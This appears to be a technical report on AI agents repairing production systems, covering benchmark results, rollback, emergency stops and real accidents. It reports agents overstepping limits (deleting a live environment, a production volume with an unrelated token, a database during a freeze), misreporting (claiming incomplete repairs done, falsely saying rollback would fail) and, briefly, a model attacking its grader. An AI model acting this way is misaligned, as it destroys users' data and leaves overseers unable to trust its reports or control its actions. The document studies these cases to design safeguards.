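Of the 439 off-limits changes with a usable record, 261 affected a different part of the system from the fault, and only 57 changed the right setting by too much.

Agents did especially badly at noticing that a repair was incomplete. Twelve of the tasks have more than one fault. In 595 trials on those tasks, the agent applied part of the correct repair. Only 15 of those trials passed, but the agent declared the repair complete in 549 (92%).

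Completing the reference repair was often not enough either. Of the 2,967 trials with a usable record, 1,638 contained every action in that repair, and 966 of those (59%) passed. Of the rest, 340 failed only because the service hadn't recovered, for instance because a queue was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records. In 329, the agent failed a safety check, often by spoiling its own work. In 38 of these, it had corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

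In Fu and colleagues' data, the agent never carried out the full repair in about two thirds of the failures with a usable record. Choosing the right actions is therefore still a bigger problem than knowing when to stop. Fu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to stop is the main obstacle, but their figures support this only for agents that have already chosen the right actions.

A separate program should wait to confirm that the repair holds, and the agent should lose its permission to make changes as soon as it declares the repair finished. Among agents that had applied the full repair, those that declared success within two minutes of the last correct action passed 72% of the time, and those that took ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. Harder tasks don't explain the gap, because it also appears between attempts at the same task. But many agents used the extra time to make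 more changes, and those that did passed 53% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that changed nothing further.

More reasoning helped little. Across eight of the models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest effort level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

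A smaller experiment shows how a single check can mislead an agent. The researchers changed one task so that an outside process brought the fault back about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database once, during the second in which the database worked, and taken that success as proof of a repair. On the unchanged task, all 17 reports were correct, so the agent probably wasn't bluffing.

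### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and 13 of them use the same application. With three runs per setting, one lucky run changes a model's score on a task by 33 points. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's average runs from 43% to 74% and overlaps widely with that of Claude Opus 5.5. The agents also had no access to a clock, which may explain why some trials ran out of time. Every task contains a fault, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone.

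Several of the researchers also have a commercial interest. The lead author works at Abundant AI, which makes training environments and data for AI laboratories, according to *Abundant*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator. The profile lists one of the paper's co-authors as a founder. A benchmark on which leading models fail is good advertising for such a business. The gates are fixed programs, so there is little room to favour a result in the scoring. But the researchers chose tasks to target weaknesses of current models, so a company's ordinary incidents may well be easier.

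In an early version of the same team's tasks, the instructions didn't say what the agent had to submit, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading program and ran its own code there. This is a reason to keep the checking program out of the agent's reach. At the shop, an agent with write access to the monitoring system could make a failed repair look successful without such an attack.

### Undoing a failed repair

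If a repair fails the check, the agent should restore the system to its state before the repair and only then try again. Otherwise it will be diagnosing its own changes along with the fault. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a rule that a program can enforce, called transactional no-regression, under which a failed repair may never leave the system worse than the agent found it.

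STRATUS measures how bad a state *s* is with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × alarms + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction, a group of at most 20 commands that succeeds or fails as a whole. STRATUS records the state, runs the commands and recomputes the score. If the score has not risen, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

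Suppose the shop gives each alarm a weight of 1, each broken agreement 10 and each unhealthy replica 2. At 03:07 it has one alarm, one broken agreement and no unhealthy replicas, so its score is 11. If the agent adds 20 replicas, none of them can get a database connection, and the score rises to 1 + 10 + 2 × 20 = 51, so STRATUS removes them. If the agent restarts the old replicas instead, the score falls to 0 and STRATUS keeps the change, although checkout will fail again 27 minutes later. The rule depends on what the score measures, and this score doesn't include the connection count.

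The proof that severity never rises above its starting value is short. Reading changes nothing. A transaction that stays has a score no higher than before, and a transaction that fails ends in the state where it began. But the proof needs three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent may change the system, and nothing else may change it in the meantime.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo restores the earlier state exactly.
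- **Limited length.** No transaction has more than 20 commands.

The limit on length is easy to enforce. A lock keeps STRATUS's own agents from writing at the same time, but engineers, the release system and customers can still make changes. Suppose the agent changes a setting in the shop's database at 03:10 and undoes the change at 03:15 by restoring a copy of the data from 03:10. If the shop sells $250 a minute and the average order is $50, the undo would erase 25 orders. Restoring a database in use to its exact earlier state can do more harm than the repair being undone, so the agent should restore only the setting it changed and leave the data alone.

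STRATUS works roughly that way. It keeps a stack of the Kubernetes objects it has changed, each with its earlier state, and restores them in reverse order. It refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for effects outside the system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

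The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction, because the proof counts only the states that other agents see between transactions. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers experience that rise.

### What STRATUS achieved

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, and the next best agent solved 6. The STRATUS paper then repeated the same problems with parts of the method switched off.

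| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retries added one solved problem without undo and seven with undo. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large, and a plausible explanation is that a failed repair makes the system harder to fix. STRATUS allows up to nine retries and needed at least five on more than 30% of the problems.

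On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9%. This result is much weaker evidence because, in eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when the broken program restarted, as the tool that caused the fault no longer recognised the program. STRATUS solved these problems by restarting programs one after another, and Chen and colleagues concede that this may not work on real faults that persist.

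*SREGym* later ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, alongside two coding agents. Repair rates across all the combinations ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%. Several people worked on both STRATUS and SREGym, so this isn't an independent test. Yang and colleagues, who built the competing system AOI, write that STRATUS ties its reasoning too closely to its actions, and that this causes safety problems and makes it brittle on long tasks. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) grades the evidence for STRATUS below that for agents already in production, but warns that every production report comes from the company that built the agent.

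### What nobody can undo

Agents rarely have a general way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found. An agent can correct its own notes and sometimes reverse a half-finished task, but reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says a full rollback needs a saved earlier state, a log of every action with side effects since then, and a reverse action for each logged action.

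Often an action can't be exactly reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides such actions into those that someone can compensate for with another action that makes the result acceptable, and those that nobody can compensate for. The table applies this distinction to the shop.

| Action | Exact undo? | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the number of replicas from 40 to 60 | Yes | None needed | The cost of 20 replicas for a few minutes |
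| Move old files to a backup volume | Yes | None needed | Nothing, if the backup volume works |
| Restart a replica during a payment | No | Complete or refund the payment | A customer who may have given up |
| Charge a card twice | No | Refund one charge | Days without the money, perhaps a bank fee |
| Email 10,000 customers that their orders failed | No | Send a correction | Customers who have already ordered elsewhere |
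| Delete order data | No | Restore last night's backup | Every order since the backup is lost |
| Delete data that has no backup | No | None | The whole loss |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. A refund bounces if the customer has closed the card account, and then a person has to deal with it. An agent should therefore never make a risky charge on its own just because the charge can be refunded.

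Resetting the agent is much easier than resetting the system, and the agent's records can then fail to match the system's state. If an agent refunds a customer, crashes, and restarts from notes it saved before the refund, it has no record of the refund and may send it again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a research system called ACRFence prevents this by keeping a separate log of irreversible actions and checking it whenever it restores an agent.

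The opposite mistake is to restore the system but keep the agent's old notes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that statements about the abandoned attempt may be out of date. If the shop's agent adds 20 replicas and STRATUS removes them, the lesson "more replicas didn't help" is still useful, but "checkout has 60 replicas" is no longer true. After every undo, the agent should read the system's state again before it plans anything.

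### Waiting under load and testing a restart

The gateway that carried out the repair can also confirm it, because it has a record of what changed and the agent can't alter its rules. For the shop's rollback, it would check during the wait that customers can pay, the connection count stays near 200, the queue of stock updates is empty, and every payment since 02:40 has a matching order.

The wait before confirming a repair should depend on how long the fault takes to appear. Incident-Arena's 180-second wait would be too short for the shop. Three minutes after a restart, the leaking service uses about 233 connections, and errors and delays are at normal levels. In the benchmark, a further check can catch a temporary repair like this because the researchers know which fault they planted. A company doesn't know which fault it has, so it needs to wait at least as long as the fault took to appear,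 which was 27 minutes in the shop.

Certain requests cause the leak, so it slows down when there is less traffic. At 150 requests a second, the 27 minutes contain 243,000 requests. If traffic falls by half at 04:00, the same leak needs 54 minutes to use up the connections. The gateway should therefore wait for a number of requests as well as a number of minutes before confirming the repair. It can also extrapolate from the connection count, which has reached 255 five minutes after a restart. At the current rate of growth, the remaining 245 connections will last another 22 minutes, so the gateway can reject the repair at 03:15 instead of waiting for them to run out at 03:37.

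A restart test catches changes that exist only in the running program. After the rollback, the gateway can restart one of the 40 replicas and confirm that it comes back with version 8.13. It should also confirm that the release system lists 8.13 as the current version. Restarting the shared database to test a setting would do more harm than good, since every service would lose its connections. The gateway can instead compare the database's running value with the saved configuration.

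Catching both problems requires a restart test and a wait, because a restart hides the leak and the unsaved setting shows up only after a restart.

### Limiting attempts and handing over

STRATUS's results support letting an agent try more than once, provided it can undo each failure. But nine retries are acceptable in a laboratory, where failures don't affect customers. At the shop, a reasonable limit is two attempts for a repair that the gateway can fully undo, and one for any other.

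The limit works only if the gateway recognises a recurrence. If it closes the incident when the alarm clears at 03:10, it treats the alarm at 03:37 as a new incident and gives the agent a fresh set of attempts. The gateway should keep the incident open until the wait is over, and count a second alarm on the same service within, say, two hours as a failure of the earlier repair.

Calling an engineer after the first failed attempt is better than waiting until the last one fails. Suppose each attempt takes eight minutes, including the check, and the engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in. If the agent calls only after two failures, the engineer starts work 36 minutes after the first attempt began. If the agent calls after the first failure and keeps working, the engineer starts after 28 minutes, which saves $2,000 if the outage loses $250 of sales a minute. The drawback is that the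 engineer is woken unnecessarily if the second attempt succeeds.

The engineer needs the investigation, which Google's system already posts to its incident page, and also an exact account of what the agent did to production. For the shop, a useful handover would contain:

- each change, with its time and the value before and after;
- which changes the gateway has undone, and which are still in place;
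- effects that nobody can undo, such as payments that a restart interrupted;
- the causes the agent ruled out, with the evidence;
- any change still in progress.

The most important part of the record is the list of changes still in place. An engineer who doesn't know that the agent raised the connection limit to 1,000 may misread a count of 600 as healthy. The gateway should write this list from its own log, because the agents in Incident-Arena often declared partial repairs complete. The agent should also lose its permission to change the service when the engineer takes over, so that the two don't work against each other.

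### Circuit breakers and the emergency stop

A circuit breaker that counts failures across all services helps when an agent makes the same mistake in many places, which limits for each incident don't catch. The shop's breaker might block an agent's changes to all services once the gateway has undone three of its repairs within an hour. If the agent averages one repair an hour and the gateway undoes a tenth of them, this breaker would trip by chance about once in three months, which is tolerable.

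The breaker still needs the gateway's rate limit, because an agent can start many wrong repairs before the first check finishes. With a limit of three repairs every ten minutes and a check that takes ten minutes, at most six repairs would start before the breaker trips. A slow fault like the leak needs a stricter limit, because its check can take 27 minutes.

People also need a way to stop all the agents at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a "Red Button" in Google's gateway with three separate functions: pausing every agent action in progress, blocking new actions, and withdrawing L3 permission from all agents. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest of the three and means that a person must again approve each change. It suits a large outage in which the agents' investigations are still useful but their judgement about repairs is doubtful.

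Pausing is hard because a half-finished change can be worse than a finished one or none. If an engineer pauses the shop's rollback when 20 replicas run the old version and 20 run the new one, half of them keep leaking. A pause halfway through a switch between two copies of a database could leave the shop with no copy that accepts orders. Each action in the gateway's registry therefore needs a rule for whether a pause stops it immediately, lets the current step finish, or undoes the change.

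The stop button has to act on the gateway and on the agents' credentials. Stopping the agent's own program isn't enough, because a cloud carries out a request it has already accepted even if the sender has stopped running. The button must also work when the systems around it fail. Engineers can't press it if they have to log in through a service that is part of the outage. A company can test the button in a drill by starting a harmless series of agent changes on a test service, pressing the button and measuring the time until the last change stops.

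When an engineer lifts a block on all actions, the gateway should discard any repairs that were waiting and make each agent investigate again. Someone may have fixed the fault by hand during the block, so the waiting repairs may no longer make sense.

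## Accidents in production and what would have prevented them

In three widely reported accidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted part of a live system. Each agent had more access than its task required, and narrower credentials would probably have prevented all three accidents. None is known to have caused permanent data loss, although one company's customers, mostly car rental firms, spent a weekend without their last three months of bookings. In October 2025, conventional automation with no language model caused a much larger outage at AWS, through mistakes that an AI agent could also make.

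### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in one region after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

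A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. This deletion is therefore the closest of the three to what an operations agent does, but nobody has published what the issue was.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It calls the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer contacted Amazon about it. GeekWire notes that the region was in mainland China.

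The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Amazon conceded that AI tools were involved, though it called this a coincidence. In its public statement, it called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and it didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The accident required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't mean an engineer was equally likely to make it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates with or without them.

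The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving Amazon's assistant Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event did occur, but in another part of Amazon.

Afterwards, AWS required peer review for access to production. Kiro already asks for authorisation by default, but an engineer who has just given the agent a task may approve its plan without much thought. A colleague seeing the plan for the first time is more likely to question a deletion.

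### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes an accident on Friday, 24 April 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

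The agent searched for an access token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed every operation in the account. The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, with a single request to Railway's API. The deletion took nine seconds.

The volume's backups disappeared with it because Railway stored them in the same place. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing them from payment records, calendars and emails.

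Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered all the deleted data and keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site. Crane agrees that Railway restored the data, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Techzine had reported that months of data could not be fully recovered, but that was no longer true.

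About two days passed between the deletion and the recovery, though Railway's chief executive says the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Crane posted a public message to him within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. A backup is little use if nobody on call knows it exists or how to restore it, so a company should practise restoring one before giving an agent write access.

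Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. Those limits might not have prevented the deletion, because PocketOS's domains presumably belonged to production, and a token restricted to that environment could still have deleted the production volume. The safest token for this job would allow only changes to domains.

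Railway already had a control that would have prevented the loss. When a person deleted a volume on its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. But deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the accident, according to *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway added the delay to the API after the PocketOS accident. Agents tend to use the same interfaces as other programs, so a confirmation box on a website doesn't protect against them.

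When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its headline from this explanation. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible account whether or not it matches what produced the action. The deletion request is better evidence, and it shows that an instruction against destructive commands didn't stop the agent from sending one.

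### Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing it and had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. It still deleted a live database containing records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent was doing development work but had permission to change production data.

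The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described the rollback function, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that customers could restore a whole project with one click.

The severity of the accident is disputed. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts, and considers "production" a grand term for a project he had built quickly to try out the product. The damage was therefore probably small, but the same permissions would have allowed the same deletion at a real business. Masad said it "should never be possible".

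The false statement about recovery is especially dangerous for an engineer on call. Suppose the shop's agent damages the orders table at 03:10 and wrongly reports that no recent backup exists. If the engineer believes the report, they might restore last week's copy and lose a week of orders that were still recoverable. The engineer should get the list of backups from the backup system, not from the agent that caused the damage.

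Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is the stronger fix because it removes the agent's access to production databases, while a planning mode can fail if the software enforcing it has a bug. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its planning mode, after an agent had deleted files despite being told not to run anything.

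### Bad advice at Amazon's online shop

An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without changing anything itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, customers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

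Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. But Wharton mentions internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and Roytburg reports, citing the Financial Times, that someone quickly deleted the reference to AI.

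Amazon hasn't disclosed what the engineer was trying to do, what the advice was or how much damage it caused, and it isn't clear whether this was the six-hour outage. By Amazon's account, though, it was a case of the confused deputy, in which the tool gave wrong advice and an engineer with the necessary permissions followed it. Operations agents can cause the same error because they rely on runbooks. If the shop's runbook still recommends a repair for a database the shop replaced last year, an agent can quote the runbook accurately and still give wrong advice. Showing each document's date next to the advice would give the engineer a reason to check it.

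### An outage caused by ordinary automation

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours and disrupted many of the company's main services in its Northern Virginia region. It began in a program that manages the DNS records for DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent Enactors, in separate locations for safety, apply the plans.

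The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in an unlucky order. With invented plan numbers, the order was this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the one in use, and starts to apply it. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner writes many more plans. Enactor B quickly applies plan 120 everywhere, then starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
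3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 120 with plan 100. Its check is out of date, and it doesn't repeat it.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old, although it is now in use. The main address no longer points to any machine.
5. The deletion also leaves the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor can apply a newer plan.

At 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address began to fail. Engineers identified the DNS fault 50 minutes later and restored the records by hand at 2:25 AM.

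This is the same kind of error as an engineer approving a rollback based on a check that is 15 minutes old. The remedy is to make the check and the change a single step, so that an Enactor can replace a plan only if the plan in use at that moment is older. The clean-up also needs a rule against deleting a plan that is in use.

Restoring the DNS records didn't end the outage, because other automatic systems had developed problems. The table lists the DNS clean-up and three of these other systems.

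| Automatic system | What went wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| DNS clean-up | It deleted the plan in use | Restored the records by hand |
| Manager of the physical servers | Its attempts to re-register servers timed out and queued up again faster than it could finish them | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines |
| Health checks for load balancers | They removed healthy capacity because new machines had no network connection yet | Switched off automatic failover |
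| Host replacement in Redshift, a data warehouse | It tried to replace machines while no new ones could start, which left databases unavailable | Stopped the backlog from growing, then restored the databases, some only the next day |

AWS calls the server manager's problem congestive collapse, and it fits the pattern of the metastable failures described earlier. AWS had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several measures before one worked.

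None of these failures required a language model, and replacing one with a script wouldn't prevent them. They came from outdated checks, deletions that ignored current use, and automatic repairs that assumed the rest of the system was healthy. A repair agent can make all three mistakes. It can also make some that this automation couldn't, such as searching for a stray token or inventing a reason why data is unrecoverable. The Enactors, for example, could only apply plans.

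In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares putting AI agents on call to automating a control system, and calls the agents the most complex software people have ever built. If he is right, a company that adds an agent should expect new interactions between automated systems as well as mistakes by the agent.

The outage also showed that short-lived credentials can expire when an agent may be unable to renew them. AWS's Security Token Service, which issues them, had errors and delays in the region from 11:51 PM to 1:19 AM. If a repair agent got a 60-minute credential just before the outage, it would have expired by 12:51 AM, and the agent might not have been able to renew it. A company therefore needs a tested emergency login for its engineers that doesn't depend on the affected region.

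AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. An action gateway applies the same kind of limit to an agent.

### What these cases can't show

Most of the agents in these accidents were coding tools. None was a dedicated operations product such as AWS DevOps Agent or Azure SRE Agent, which have narrower tools and, in some cases, approval steps. Their absence isn't evidence that they are safe, since companies have little reason to disclose small accidents.

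News coverage also favours dramatic stories. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while an agent that correctly restarts a server attracts no attention. Some stories have very little evidence behind them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent had erased a finished season of a competition show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, and the only undisputed technical fact is that the backup system failed.

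Accounts of agents working without accidents are less common and often come from vendors. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that Amazon's Kiro team uses on its own alarms. Early one Sunday, the agent investigated stalled responses and reached a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and a person decides what to do. The account suggests that Amazon's engineers find the agent useful, but a success that the agent's maker chose to publish doesn't show how often accidents happen either.

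*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, describes part of the method. Cyera collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found real damage in 137 of those 344, including 65 deletions of data.

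These figures appear inconsistent. If only 137 of the 344 cases involved real damage, at least 51 of the 188 didn't, although Cyera describes all 188 as damaging. The 188 may reflect a broader definition of damage, or the news report may contain a mistake. RIAMO also presents the 13-hour AWS outage as fact, without Amazon's objections, and doesn't mention that PocketOS got its data back. Cyera sells products that protect companies from their own agents, so it benefits from a large number. Anyone using the tally should first check how Cyera removed duplicates, what it counted as damage and how it treated disputed cases.

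Even a complete count of accidents would not be enough to calculate how often they happen, because it would leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. If companies had given agents a million tasks in that period, 137 damaging cases would be about one in 7,300, but with a billion tasks they would be about one in 7.3 million. The cases are still useful for working out which controls would have helped.

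### Accidents compared with controls

The verdicts in the table are judgements based on incomplete public accounts. "Yes" means the control would have prevented the damage or made it quick to reverse.

| Accident | Narrower credentials | Separate backups | Delayed deletion | Peer review | Action gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, without the right to delete the environment | No: nobody has reported lost data | Perhaps, if it covered the whole environment | Probably | Yes, if it had no tool for deleting environments |
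| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, with a token for domains only | Yes, if PocketOS could restore them itself | Yes | Only if Railway's API required it | Only if the agent couldn't find another token |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, without access to production | Yes: this is how Lemkin recovered | Unclear: the exact command isn't public | Yes, if the system enforced it | Yes, if it enforced the freeze |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | No: an engineer acted on the advice | No sign of lost data | No sign of a deletion | Perhaps, if the reviewer knew the wiki was out of date | Perhaps, if it checked the advice against current data |
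| AWS, October 2025 | No: the automation needed this access | No, though a saved plan might have sped up recovery | Probably | No: there are too many updates to review | Only if it checked again at the moment of each change |

Narrower credentials would have stopped all three deletions by agents. They wouldn't have helped at Amazon's retail site, where the engineer was allowed to make the change, or with the DNS automation, which misused access it needed for its normal work. In those cases, something has to check the change itself.

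Delayed deletion can help without anyone having to predict the mistake. It would probably have helped even with the DNS fault. If the clean-up had kept plan 100 for another hour, DynamoDB's address would have led to a somewhat outdated list of machines instead of none, and an Enactor could have replaced that plan with a newer one.

The delay is also cheap. If the shop pays 8 cents a month for each gigabyte of storage, keeping a deleted 10-terabyte volume for two more days would cost about $53. The delay doesn't suit every deletion, though. When an agent deletes temporary files because a disk is full, the disk stays full until the files are gone, which is one reason to restrict that repair to files that a program can recreate.

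A fixed delay also works only if somebody notices the loss in time. Crane noticed within minutes because the deleted database was in constant use. No program had read the shop's "orders-archive" volume for 60 days, so its loss might go unnoticed until long after a 48-hour delay had ended. For rarely used data, the delay should be longer than the usual gap between uses, and the owner should get a message when the delay starts.

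## Measuring an agent's error rate and widening its scope

A company can count every run of its own agent, which readers of accident reports cannot do. It needs separate counts for each problem class and each kind of error, because an agent with a high overall success rate can still make many harmful repairs. Showing that an error is rare takes a long time, because the agent needs about 300 cases in a row without that error to support a claim that its rate is below 1%. A new model or a change to the systems it repairs can make the old cases irrelevant. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Lenovo have published some figures from their own deployments, but none has published all of these counts for an AI agent that makes repairs.

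### Five error rates

Suppose the shop's agent has handled 200 alarms in one problem class. Real faults caused 140 of them, and 60 were false. Of the real faults, 20 needed a person, for instance because a rollback would have made orders unreadable. The agent escalated 12 of those 20 and made a repair for each of the remaining 128 real faults. It also changed something after 15 of the false alarms, so it made 143 changes in all.

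| Error | What to count | Out of | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Faults for which the agent named the wrong cause | Faults for which it named any cause | 16 of 128 (12.5%) |
| Harmful action | Changes that damaged something or made the incident worse | All changes | 4 of 143 (2.8%) |
| Repair that didn't last | Faults that came back | Repairs that cleared the alarm | 29 of 116 (25%) |
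| Missed escalation | Incidents that needed a person but that the agent handled alone | All incidents that needed a person | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Needless action | False alarms after which the agent changed something | All false alarms | 15 of 60 (25%) |

All 60 false alarms cleared by themselves, and 116 of the agent's repairs cleared their alarms. A dashboard would therefore show that 176 of 200 alarms, or 88%, cleared without an engineer, though 60 of those would have cleared even if the agent had done nothing. The four harmful changes could be the year's most expensive events, but preventing all of them would raise the success rate by at most two percentage points.

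An experiment in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* shows the same problem. Fixed rules and a language model acting directly restored the system at similar rates, in 66% and 64% of trials, but the language model degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy before the repair, compared with 19.8% for the rules. GuardedAct, a framework that tries repairs in a copy of the system first, restored the system in 87.4% of trials and degraded 5.2% of healthy services.

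A single overall error rate also changes with the mix of alerts, even if the agent stays the same. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests an agent that investigates security alerts. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and flagged 85 of 319 harmless events as attacks, so it was right in 88% of cases. If only one alert in ten were a real attack, the same agent would be right in 76% of cases, and 71% of the alerts it flagged would be harmless.

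An agent can lower its rate of wrong diagnoses by naming a cause less often, so the team should also record how often the agent gives no answer.

### Why rates from different tests don't multiply

Multiplying a diagnosis score from one benchmark by a repair score from another can give the wrong overall success rate. Suppose half of an agent's incidents are routine and half are hard. The agent correctly diagnoses all the routine incidents and half of the hard ones, or 75% overall. Given a correct diagnosis, it chooses the right repair for every routine incident and 20% of the hard ones, so it would score 60% on a repair benchmark that had the same mix of incidents and supplied the diagnoses. Multiplying the two scores gives 45%, but the agent actually diagnoses and repairs 55% of incidents correctly, because most of the incidents it diagnoses are routine ones that it can also repair.

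If the repair score comes from a benchmark with only hard faults, the forecast is 75% × 20% = 15%. If it comes from one with only routine faults, the forecast is 75%. Multiplying the two rates is a mistake when the agent isn't equally likely to choose the right repair for every incident it diagnoses correctly. Benchmarks also differ in their models, tools and definitions of success. The 47% calculated earlier from two benchmarks therefore isn't a forecast for any real system.

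Even a single agent's diagnosis rate differs between a benchmark and production. *OpsAgent* (2025) reports that an agent at the computer maker Lenovo correctly diagnosed 84% of production incidents, a higher rate than on the OpenRCA benchmark. Its developers attribute the difference to the extra context that comes with production alarms. At another company, an agent could do worse in production than on the benchmark. The shop can avoid this problem by following each incident from the alarm to the final check and recording every error.

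### How many clean cases are enough

Let *e* be the true error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* in a row are free of errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *e*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *e* is about −*e*, so *e* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After 300 clean cases, the shop can say the error rate is below 1%, and after 1,200, below 0.25%. At ten cases a month, 300 cases take two and a half years and 1,200 take ten years.

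An agent whose true error rate is 1% has a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error. If the shop tests 20 classes with that error rate, it should expect one to pass by chance.

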